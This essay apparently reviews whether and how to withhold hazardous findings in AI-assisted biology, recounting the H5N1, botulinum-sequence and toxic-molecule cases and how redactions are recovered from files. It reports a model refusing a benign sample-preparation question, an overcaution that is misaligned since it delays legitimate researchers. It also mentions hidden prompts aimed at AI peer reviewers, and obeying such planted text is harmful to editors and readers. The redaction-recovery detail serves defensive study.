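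The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence that practical skill holds novices back. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety filters turned off, and half had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Since nearly all the novices failed even when they could ask a chatbot questions, a paper alone seems unlikely to get them through. Together with the results from Zhang and colleagues, the trial suggests that chatbots help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, also raises this possibility. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect.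 When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots raised success about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples for analysis. Models that anyone can download answered it, and an expert colleague rated two of their answers above the one from the older Claude Opus 5. The refusal delayed an honest researcher, and an attacker could have switched models just as easily.

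Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the secrecy is necessary. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that companies disclosed so little about many of their tests that readers had to take the results on trust. Some of the missing details, such as the range of possible scores, seemed harmless to disclose. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on cremieux.xyz sponsored by an AI company, an anonymous biologist goes further and argues that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. Within an hour, the biologist found several apparent errors in one of Anthropic's available biology benchmarks, including mouse data treated as human. Outsiders cannot check the company's unpublished biosecurity tests in this way.

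The argument from practical skill has since become weaker. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes what researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND found when they reread the chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong's trial. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the chatbot group had requested the right pieces but only 12 of them (21%) had completed the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

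The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%. The chatbots had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

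The 41% is an upper limit, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The figure covers only one task, and better advice from newer models does not prove that novices could now complete the whole sequence. Still, 31 of the 60 made a mistake that correct information could have prevented, and a clear protocol provides that information. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case for publishing detailed methods more than the case for publishing findings.

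The need for practical skill may also be a lower barrier than it sounds. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. Robots can also do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a laboratory robot joined pieces of DNA by following instructions written by an AI model.

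### The case for restraint

A single successful attacker could be enough to cause widespread harm, even if defenders outnumber attackers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to obtain. A defence may take years to develop and then have to reach billions of people. If publication gives both sides the same information at the same time, the attacker may be able to use it first.

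Withholding a result can be justified even when an attack is unlikely. In the hypothetical starting case, each group with access to the paper had only a 3 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack, yet publishing still led to more deaths than it prevented. AI also increases the number of research groups that can produce such results, which makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge a hazard and publish.

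This reasoning can justify withholding almost anything, however slightly publication would raise the risk, if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. The anonymous biologist objects to this kind of argument and wants evidence instead of vivid scenarios. But a larger catastrophe also makes defences more valuable. If a paper would help both an attacker who wants to start a pandemic and a team trying to stop one, a higher possible death toll increases both the harm and the benefit of publishing. The decision then depends on which of them the paper would help more.

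*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends asking, both before and after an experiment, whether its result is too dangerous to publish. It also recommends choosing the form of disclosure that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Its cases include the H5N1 bird flu research. By this test, the case for withholding details is strongest when they would help someone make a pathogen that spreads and only a few defenders need them. A working protocol is much more likely to fit this description than a general finding, and researchers can send it directly to the defenders who need it.

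## What happened when hazardous findings were redacted before?

In 2011 the US government tried to arrange this kind of direct sharing for two papers on H5N1 bird flu and gave up within months. In 2013 a journal published a report on a botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence. In 2022 a drug-discovery company announced that its AI model had proposed thousands of toxic molecules, but held back the details. In each case it helps to ask what the authors removed, who could still get it, whether the removal reduced the risk, and what scientists lost.

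### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. In 2011 nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily between mammals. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

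The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and genetic details that would let someone repeat the work. The request was not binding, and board members considered it unprecedented in the life sciences, according to official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government promised to set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need to get the details.

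The plan to omit details from two H5N1 studies depended on a promised channel for sharing those details with researchers who needed them. The journals signalled that they would comply if such a channel existed, according to *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier's team disagreed with the request but sent *Science* a revised version. At least the outline of the work was already public by then. Fouchier had described it at a conference in September and afterwards to journalists, according to a statement from *Science* reposted in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*.

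In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to look for a solution. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security, then discussed who would qualify for the details, which organisation would decide, how to send the details and whether they would stay secret. They concluded that nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details, because the laboratories that needed them were in many countries with different laws. They also thought that redaction would achieve little, since the methods were standard and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

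These two objections are hard to reconcile. If experts could easily fill the gaps, some of the laboratories watching for dangerous flu strains could have done so too, and redaction would have hindered them less than the group feared. The choice of participants may also have affected the outcome. CIDRAP reports that the WHO had mostly invited people involved in the research, in supplying the original viruses or in carrying out a solution. Only two participants reportedly opposed full publication. One was Paul Keim, the NSABB's chair, who wanted the redacted papers published quickly because he thought the warning alone would encourage governments to prepare for a pandemic.

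Redaction also faced a legal obstacle. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) recall that the board learned redaction was not feasible, partly because export controls required the researchers to publish all of their methods and results or none. Export rules generally exempt openly published research, but a section withheld from the public and sent to selected laboratories abroad can lose that exemption and need a licence.

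The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. By then officials had in effect ruled out redaction, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, so members had to choose between full publication and none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that ruling out redaction had only "kicked the can down the road". CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that a National Institutes of Health (NIH) official rejected the accusation that the agency had planned a biased meeting.

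The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the official explanation, which is that the evidence had changed. After reading the researchers' clarifications, the majority concluded that the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone cause harm soon. Unpublished data from the field had made the genetic details look more useful for surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding information they needed. The minority thought Fouchier's data could immediately help someone cause harm, and doubted that surveillance laboratories could do much with it in the near term.

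The votes are consistent with either account, and both may be true. A member who still preferred redaction, but preferred full publication to no publication, would have voted with the majority.

The journals published both papers in full in May and June 2012, after the dispute had delayed them by about half a year. During the delay, the authors, reviewers, officials and advisers had the details, but most flu laboratories did not. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. This is mild evidence that publishing them was not a disaster, but we can infer little from it about whether redaction would have made the world safer, because a rare attack may not have happened yet and an abandoned attempt would probably never become known.

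The delay probably set science back only a little. In January, 39 flu scientists announced a 60-day moratorium on related experiments, which lasted about a year and slowed the field more. Permanent redaction would have done more harm, and not only through lost surveillance. In *Should the New Flu Stay Secret, or Does Secrecy Kill* (Zimmer, 2011), the virologist Vincent Racaniello argues that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh look at a problem. A list of vetted recipients would tend to exclude them.

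### The missing botulinum sequence

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a sick baby made the first new type of botulinum toxin found in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team said the available antitoxins did not work against this type. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database. Its editors waived the rule and published two papers without the sequence, which they planned to add once someone had developed an antitoxin, as Helen Branswell reported in *Scientific American*. Casadevall and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons.

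At first the decision had plenty of support. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom the editors had consulted, called it "responsible and prudent" in a report carried by the public radio station WKNO (2013). Casadevall and colleagues also praised it, though Relman was one of them and all six had signed the NSABB's published case for redacting the H5N1 papers. But they asked how responsible scientists would get the data, who would count as responsible, and when the secrecy would end, questions that nobody had settled before publication.

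It was unclear who had decided to withhold the sequence. The journal's editors wrote that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without it, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. A reader could easily take this to mean that the government wanted the sequence kept secret. George Korch, a senior health official, wrote in the same journal a year later that the government had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor set conditions on publication (*Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, 2014). One of the journal's editors said that withholding it had been Arnon's idea.

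The editors had expected the team to share its data and bacteria with reputable scientists. NPR's investigation *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that the team had not done so, and that federal officials had been asking for the strain since well before the papers came out. The officials needed the bacteria, but not the sequence, to learn whether the government's stockpiled antitoxin worked.

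| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks for the strain |
| May 2012 | Officials from several agencies meet Arnon and ask for it again |
| October 2013 | The journal publishes the papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists publish the sequence |
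| June 2015 | CDC and University of Wisconsin scientists publish their antitoxin tests |

Scientists outside the government could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for even part of it, which he said would have helped laboratories worldwide to diagnose patients. Arnon told him to search online for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently to explain why he could not share it. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at Wisconsin, said that without the strain or the sequence he could not tell whether this one was a new type. Arnon worried about hackers and California's public records law, and his team deleted emails that might have contained sensitive information.

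The main reason for secrecy disappeared once others could test the toxin. CIDRAP reports that the CDC and Wisconsin team found that an existing antitoxin completely blocked it in mice and in nerve cells. The toxin was a hybrid of known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the work, guessed that the California team had used an older, less potent military antitoxin. The California team still had some reason for alarm. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, notes that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than they neutralise the standard botulinum toxins.

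Arnon's team withheld the sequence because it believed there was no treatment, but it also kept the strain, which prevented others from discovering that there was one. If the CDC had received the bacteria when it first asked, it might have had the answer before the papers appeared, and the journal might have had nothing to redact. Instead, for more than two years, the government did not know whether its stockpile would protect people against a toxin it considered a possible weapon. Fourteen months after the redaction, KRCU (2014), another public radio station, reported that the stockpile worked.

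Most of this harm came from withholding the bacteria rather than from leaving the sequence out of the papers. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarises, Keim thought the journal was right to publish the warning without the sequence, but that the California team could have shared the sequence with other researchers in confidence. Because it did not, government scientists had to work the sequence out again from the bacteria. Keim suggested that in future a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data and release it on a fixed date, so that nobody could use secrecy to hold back a competitor.

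The benefit is harder to establish, because nobody can say whether withholding the sequence stopped anyone from making the toxin. The sequence stayed unpublished for 14 months, but Rummel doubted for technical reasons that it would have helped such people much, and the danger was smaller than the authors believed. One of the journal's peer reviewers, quoted by NPR, agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought that a paper without it was of little value to medicine or defence. The reviewer advised the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything. Waiting would have avoided a paper nobody could check, but it would have delayed the public warning, and it would have helped defenders only if they had the strain in the meantime.

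### The 40,000 molecules

The 2022 case concerns chemistry, but biologists and AI companies still cite it as a warning about AI and weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, used a generative model to propose new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference on new technologies. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had the model favour toxic molecules rather than avoid them. In about six hours it proposed roughly 40,000 candidates. These included some known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic, though nobody made any of the new ones.

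The team published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They meant it as a warning to other drug-discovery companies, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) explains. The commentary gave the general idea, the running time and the number of molecules, but left out the new structures and the details needed to repeat the exercise. In slides titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez reviewed the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more details from a version the team had already censored. The paper took five months to publish and then came out by accident, before anyone had told the team.

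*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, not that the resulting molecules were toxic. Chemists who already use such models need little evidence to believe that redirecting one is easy. But the claim that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than existing nerve agents depends on the company's own predictions, which outsiders could not examine without the redacted details. Even with those details, testing the claim would have meant making suspected chemical weapons.

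Much of the attention went to the less certain claim. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), a podcast description, said the model could "design thousands of new biochemical weapons in a matter of hours", when it had produced thousands of predictions. The figure was still in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the Japanese edition of an article on AI and bioweapons. The article also reports that many scientists consider today's safeguards sufficient.

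Some specialists thought the commentary exaggerated the danger. A response a few weeks later, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and noted that the world already has enough chemical weapons. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Margaret Kosal, who studies weapons and emerging technology, said that a well-equipped state programme might find such tools useful but would still need skilled chemists, materials and safe handling to turn a predicted molecule into a weapon. A new molecule would be harder to work with than a known one because nobody has studied its properties.

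If Kosal is right, the withheld list was less dangerous than it sounded, but the team also gave up less by withholding it than if it had been a list of proven weapons. The list was not hard to replace either, since the team had used publicly available data, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". People at other companies with similar models and knowledge of chemistry could therefore have produced their own list. The redaction mainly held back people without those skills, who were also the least able to make anything on the list.

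In Bostrom's terms, the authors removed a data hazard but published an idea hazard, and they drew a great deal of attention to it. Ekins lists contacts with the White House, a phone call from the FBI, talks to arms-control bodies and coverage in more than a dozen news outlets. Some of that attention reached the people who could tighten safeguards, as the authors wanted, but it may also have reached people with worse motives. Nobody has measured either effect. Ekins seems unsure whether the benefits outweighed the risks. He credits the publication with getting more people to think about dual use, then asks whether it should "have even happened", and recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting such work.

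### When a computer can produce the result again

The botulinum sequence stayed secret for as long as it did because anyone who wanted to read it needed a sample of the bacteria, and even the CDC had to wait for one. With H5N1, an expert might have guessed the missing details, but confirming the guess would have taken a high-security laboratory and live animals. The 2022 molecules had no such protection, because someone with a computer, public data and a suitable model could generate replacements. AI agents have since reduced the skill this takes.

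A second run would probably propose different molecules, but someone who wanted any molecule that worked would not care. Removing a list of AI designs therefore protects the public only until someone else runs a similar search. To withhold the capability itself, an author would also have to withhold the prompt or the model. This is why several of Ekins's recommendations are about controlling who can use a model and how, rather than what its users publish.

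Laboratory results are much harder to regenerate than designs. Another team could rerun the design step of Anthropic's protein-binder project in days, but would have to make and test its own proteins to find out which ones worked. For a hazardous project of this kind, a table showing which designs succeeded could help an attacker more than the full list of candidates. Authors who think of sequences as the dangerous part may overlook the table.

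Regeneration also changes how much withholding harms science. Honest researchers who cannot get a withheld list of designs can often generate a similar one and use it to test a screening system or look for a treatment, which nobody could do with the botulinum sequence. But they cannot use their own list to check whether the original claims were true. To check whether the predicted scores for the 2022 molecules were accurate, a chemist would still need those molecules and the model that scored them.

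## Can a redacted figure be recovered from the published file?

A redacted figure can often be recovered if the author only covered the content. A page with a black box over a sequence looks as safe as one with the sequence removed, but the sequence may still be in the file. If the author removed the content, nobody can recover it from that file, though another file in the same release may still contain it. When a journal withheld the botulinum sequence in 2013, the papers it published did not contain the sequence, so nobody could recover it from them.

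A PDF, the format in which most people download papers, stores a page as runs of text, fonts, images, and instructions for drawing lines and shapes. A viewer program displays the page by following the instructions in order. A black box is one more instruction, so the viewer paints the words, then paints the box over them, and the words stay in the file. Daring Fireball's *Trump Justice Department Dopes Made the Rookiest of Rookie Mistakes* (2025), a post on a technology blog, compares this to covering text with sticky notes. Slides, word-processor documents and editable figures work in much the same way.

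### How hidden content stays in a file

The most common redaction mistake is drawing a shape over content that remains in the file, according to *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector*, a page from Free Law Project, a non-profit that collects US court records. The habit probably comes from paper, where a thick enough marker hides the words. In a figure, the author might put a white rectangle over a label, or switch off a layer without deleting it.

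Cropping can fail for a similar reason. Many programs treat a crop as a display setting and keep the whole picture so the user can change the crop later. HKCERT's *Google Pixel flaw allowed recovery of redacted, cropped images* mentions such a problem in Google Docs, where people with view-only access to a document could recover the uncropped originals of its images.

Scientific plots carry an extra risk because software often saves them as vector graphics, which store each line, point and letter separately instead of as a grid of coloured dots. A thousand overlapping points may look like a smudge, but the file still lists the position of each one. Covering the labels leaves both the labels and the points in the file. When someone pastes a chart from a spreadsheet into a slide, the slide file can include the whole spreadsheet, even rows and sheets that the chart never showed. Converting the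 slide to a PDF usually removes the spreadsheet, but authors often upload the slide as well.

Files can also contain earlier versions of their contents. Peter Wyatt of the PDF Association, an industry body, explains that PDF software can save a change by adding it to the end of the file, leaving the earlier version in place, and he gives a detailed example in *A case study in PDF forensics* (2025). Word-processor documents may keep comments and tracked changes. An image file may contain a small preview of the unedited picture, along with metadata such as the file's author, its date or the location of a photograph.

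An interactive figure on a website may show only the points a reader has selected after the browser has already downloaded the full dataset, so the filter doesn't withhold the hidden points. Removing material completely from a PDF also doesn't withhold it if it still appears in the code, source data or agent's log published with the PDF, or in a separate database like the one where Adaptyv and Anthropic put their binder sequences.

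Blurring a label keeps some of the information because different words produce different blurs. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2023) examines how redactions fail in PDFs. The version posted in 2022 cites earlier research that used a statistical model to recover text from blurred and pixelated images. A solid box that replaces the pixels is much safer.

Authors should not count on a journal to catch any of this. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported that prompts aimed at AI reviewers had appeared in published papers. Authors usually hide such prompts from human readers, for instance in white or tiny type. If that text can get through editing and typesetting, the text under a black box probably can too.

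### How often people only cover the text

Free Law Project built X-Ray to find rectangles on top of text in PDFs. It does not look for other redaction failures, so a clean result rules out only that one. In *What is X-Ray and what are "bad redactions"?*, Free Law Project says it sees the problem "almost every day". It has run the tool on millions of court documents, but X-Ray's developer said in an online discussion reproduced by frontpage that the hard part, examining and reporting the results, was still to come.

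The best count comes from Bland and colleagues, who searched an archive of more than 10 million US court documents with their own software. In 710 documents, they found 6,541 names still in the file under redaction boxes. Many of these documents also had entire paragraphs under the boxes. When they checked the software's results by hand, about 4% were false alarms. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the archive's redacted filings were sound. Dividing 710 by 10 million would understate the rate, since most court filings have nothing to redact.

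Some of these failures are the fault of the software. Bland and colleagues searched the web for redaction tools, as an ordinary user might, and tested the 11 they found. Two of the tools left all the text in the file under a black box, so a person could have used either one as intended and still published the text they meant to remove.

There is no similar count for scientific figures. Nearly all the evidence concerns words in legal and government documents, so it shows how redacting a figure can fail but not how often it does.

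### The Epstein documents

On 19 December 2025, the US Department of Justice started releasing its records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A new law required the department to release the records and protect victims' identities. Within days, people reported that they could copy text from beneath the black boxes meant to redact it. Journalists at the Washington Examiner did this with some of the documents, according to the outlet's article *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*.

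Wyatt examined a small random sample of the 4,085 PDFs in that first release and found no such failure. The department had turned the pages into images and put the black boxes into those images, so there was no text underneath. The department had made the mistake in different files, although many headlines attributed it to this release. Wyatt traced several of the reports to other documents, including court exhibits that the department had published earlier.

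The two sets of files are useful to compare because the same department produced both. In the older exhibits, someone had drawn boxes over text that was still in the file. For the new release, the department also converted photographs to a simpler format, which Wyatt thinks was meant to remove details such as a camera's serial number or location. The resulting photographs were so coarse that small writing in them was hard to read, and the PDFs lacked the structure that screen-reading software needs.

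Even in these files, Wyatt found a block of metadata that ordinary viewers do not display, naming the software that had processed the documents and the time. It was harmless, but a process designed to remove such data had not removed it. Two standard inspection tools also gave different counts of the files in an older version of the PDF format. One counted 209 and the other 3,817, because the second tool did not read changes that later saves had added. Wyatt advised to "never trust a single tool".

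The failures were worse in a much larger release on 30 January 2026. Associated Press reporters found that double-clicking some redactions exposed the text underneath, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. The department had also covered a name in one copy of a document and left it visible in another. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the errors affected about 0.001% of the material.

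The 0.001% figure looks low. The German broadcaster DW downloaded more than 800,000 files from the department's website, and 0.001% of those would be about eight files. In DW's *Epstein files* (2026), published six months after the release, its journalists reported that they had reviewed only thousands of files and found dozens that still contained identifying information. Blanche may have been counting pages or individual names, which would make the comparison less direct.

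Many of the errors DW found were unrelated to how a file stores text. In one transcript, the department had covered a survivor's name on every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. In another case, it had bleeped out a caller's phone number in one recording but released a second copy with the number audible. An author who removes a label from a figure can make the same mistake by leaving it in the caption or in an agent's log.

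According to *Defective Redactions in DOJ Court Filing Archive* (2026), an unsigned technical report, about 12,000 of the 12,220 court PDFs it covers had boxes placed over live text. That share seems too high for a general archive of court filings, many of which would need no redaction, unless the files were chosen because they were already suspected of having defective redactions.

### When the text is gone but the spacing remains

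Removing text can leave clues to what it was. In most fonts, letters have different widths. In Times New Roman, for example, "m" is wider than any other small letter, while "i", "j", "l" and "t" are equally narrow. Many redaction tools delete a word and leave a gap of exactly the same width, so that the rest of the line does not move. A reader can then rule out every word that would not fit. If the deleted word was "mineral", the reader could rule out "cat", but not "templar" or "martian", which are as wide as "mineral".

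Bland and colleagues found that Microsoft Word can add a second clue to the deleted text. Word's measurements of letters differ slightly from the font's. When Word saves a document as a PDF, it corrects for the difference by shifting some letters sideways, and it carries any remaining error along the line. The shifts after a deleted word can therefore depend on the letters it contained. They are far too small to see, since at ordinary text size they are measured in units of a six-thousandth of an inch.

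They measured the leak in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible answers:

remaining candidates ≈ original candidates ÷ 2^(bits leaked)

A typical PDF from Word leaked about 13 bits about a redacted surname. That could be enough to pick one person out of about 8,000 (2^13 is 8,192), such as the staff of a large company. To estimate this, Bland and colleagues took sentences from *New York Times* articles, put different names in the same position, removed them, and compared the spacing that was left. When they accounted for how common each surname was, the best guess was right 59% of the time in Times New Roman and 81% in Calibri, for PDFs from Word 2007 to 2016. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap leaked only 2.7 bits.

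Real documents were much harder. The 2022 version of the study reports results for 778 redactions that had the right kind of spacing. For the first two collections in the table, Bland and colleagues compared the spacing with about 7 million possible names. For the third, they used much shorter lists, including countries and nationalities.

| Documents | Redactions tested | No candidate fitted | Exactly one fitted | Median number that fitted |
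|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released under the Freedom of Information Act | 711 | 382 | 3 | 494 |
| Reports by government inspectors general | 58 | 39 | 0 | 1,081 |
| Historical national security documents | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Bland and colleagues write in their summary that they could "effectively deredact hundreds" of real redactions, but only eight of the 778 came down to a single candidate. In more than half of the cases, no name on the list fitted, usually because the list lacked the missing name in the form the software expected. They say the method is best understood as ruling out candidates. The third row suggests that it works well when the list is already short, but that row covers only nine redactions.

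Redacted text in a biology paper is most at risk of being recovered when only one or two words are removed and there are few plausible candidates. Long passages are much safer. In a sample of 100 redactions, Bland and colleagues judged 26 to be phrases too long to attack. Numbers are also safer, because digits nearly always have the same width. The gap left by a sequence printed in a font like Courier would reveal the sequence's length but not its letters.

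Turning the page into an image helps only partly. In a test with ten lines of text, the exact positions in the PDF gave an average of 2,017 distinguishable gap widths. An image at 300 dots per inch, a common print resolution, reduced this to 252, or from about 11 bits of information to 8. It is better to replace the sensitive words in the original document before making the PDF, as the US National Security Agency recommends, because the spacing then reflects the replacement. If that is impossible, an author can remove the neighbouring words as well or make every gap the same size.

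Bland and colleagues reported the flaws to the affected companies and courts. The two tools that left everything in place received public vulnerability numbers, and Microsoft said it knew about the problem in Word. The team released software for repairing bad redactions but withheld its detailed models of how Word positions letters, which an attacker could use. Around the end of 2025, X-Ray's developer said in the discussion on frontpage that they had not yet seen a redaction system that protected against this kind of attack.

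The developer also explained why Free Law Project had said little about the problem. Another participant objected that other people had probably found the weakness too, so silence would leave the people relying on these redactions exposed. The developer answered that no fix could reach the hundreds of millions of documents already in circulation. Both points are reasonable, because publishing the weakness helps people who write future documents but puts the people named in old ones at greater risk. Repair tools help only where someone can still replace the file.

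### When a crop leaves the old picture behind

In 2023, researchers described a flaw, which they called Acropalypse, that could expose parts of an image even if the user had cropped them out correctly. It affected Markup, the screenshot editor on Google's Pixel phones. When a user cropped a picture, Markup wrote the new version over the old file without shortening the file. If the new picture took up less space, the end of the old one remained after it (Security Affairs, *Acropalypse flaw in Google Pixel's Markup tool*). Most software stops reading at the marker that ends the new picture, so the user saw only a normal crop. An attacker could use the leftover data to reconstruct part of the original, according to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2023).

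The researchers reported the flaw to Google in January 2023, and Google fixed the editor on 13 March. Malwarebytes' *Google Pixel* reports that the screenshot tools in Windows 10 and 11 had a very similar flaw, which Microsoft also fixed that month. But Markup had been in use since 2018, and Kaspersky's *The secret’s out* points out that the update could not repair screenshots already shared. David Buchanan, one of the two researchers, searched his old messages and found many affected images.

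Scientists often put screenshots of design programs and laboratory instruments into papers and slides. A screenshot cropped with one of the affected tools before the fix may still contain part of what its author cut off. Copying it into a new paper could copy the leftover data too, so it is safer to remake the image.

### Has it happened in AI-assisted biology?

There seems to be no public record of anyone recovering redacted content from an AI-assisted biology paper, an AI company's laboratory report or a system card (the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and safeguards). The risk is inferred from failed redactions in other fields. The inference is strong for the mechanism, because a journal's PDF stores text in the same way as a court's, but it gives little indication of how often such failures happen. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, since few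 of these documents have marked redactions, and someone who uncovered a dangerous detail in order to use it would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

AI companies publish redacted documents about biological risk. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes measures to stop people from using its models to develop biological and other weapons. It states that the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. In another report on catastrophic risks, Anthropic replaced an appendix with the words "[Appendix redacted]". The contents list puts that heading and the next appendix on the same page, so readers cannot learn the missing appendix's title or length from it. This is better than a black box that fits the hidden text exactly and so shows its length, although readers cannot tell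 from the page's appearance whether the hidden text is still in the file.

Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) using a version of an Anthropic report that included five passages left out of the public version. Sharing such a version lets someone outside the company judge whether the redactions are reasonable, but it also creates another full copy that somebody has to protect and could email by mistake.

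### A checklist, using laundry enzymes

Suppose an AI agent has designed 12 versions of a stain-removing enzyme for laundry powder. The authors want to publish a figure of the results without the names and scores of versions 4, 9 and 11. The figure combines a bar chart made in a spreadsheet with a photograph of 12 pieces of stained cloth, each with a handwritten label. These results are harmless, but the procedure for redacting dangerous ones would be the same.

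1. Delete the data first. The authors copy the spreadsheet and delete the three rows from the copy. Hiding the rows would leave them in the file. They recalculate the average score from the nine remaining versions, since an average of all 12 could help a reader work out what is missing, and add a note that they have withheld three versions.

2. Redraw the figure. They make a new chart from the shortened spreadsheet, in a new file, because an edited copy of the old chart might keep earlier versions or the original data. They also photograph the nine remaining pieces of cloth again, so that the other three are never in the picture.

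3. Flatten it. They export the chart and photograph together as one image. Flattening comes after deletion because it preserves anything still showing, including a label that the authors have overlooked. It also stops readers from copying the scores or using a screen reader on the chart, so the authors publish the nine scores in a separate table. If they want searchable text in the image, they run text recognition on the finished version.

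4. Strip the metadata. They remove the photograph's location, the names of its editors and any hidden comments. They check the written description that screen readers use, and any code that the research software has attached to the figure. They also rename the file, which someone had called "version-9-best-result".

5. Inspect every file in the release. The authors list everything that will become public, including the paper, supplement, spreadsheet, code, prompts, agent transcripts and any data that a web figure loads. They check old versions in the code repository as well as the current one. They search each file for the withheld names and scores, using more than one inspection tool, and look at the images themselves because a text search may miss words in a picture. Free Law Project also recommends checking tables of contents and indexes, where a removed heading can survive.

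6. Have a second person test it. A colleague who did not make the figure receives exactly the files that the public will get, with a list of what should be missing. Suppose this colleague finds version 9 in an agent's description of the first photograph. The authors correct the description, rebuild the release and ask for the whole test again, since a correction can introduce a new mistake. For a hazardous project, the list would itself be sensitive, so the tester would have to be someone already allowed to see the withheld content.

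7. Plan for a leak. Before publication, the authors decide who can take the files down, whom to call at the journal and the data repository, and who needs a warning if the missing scores get out. They also record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so that they can later tell which version is circulating.

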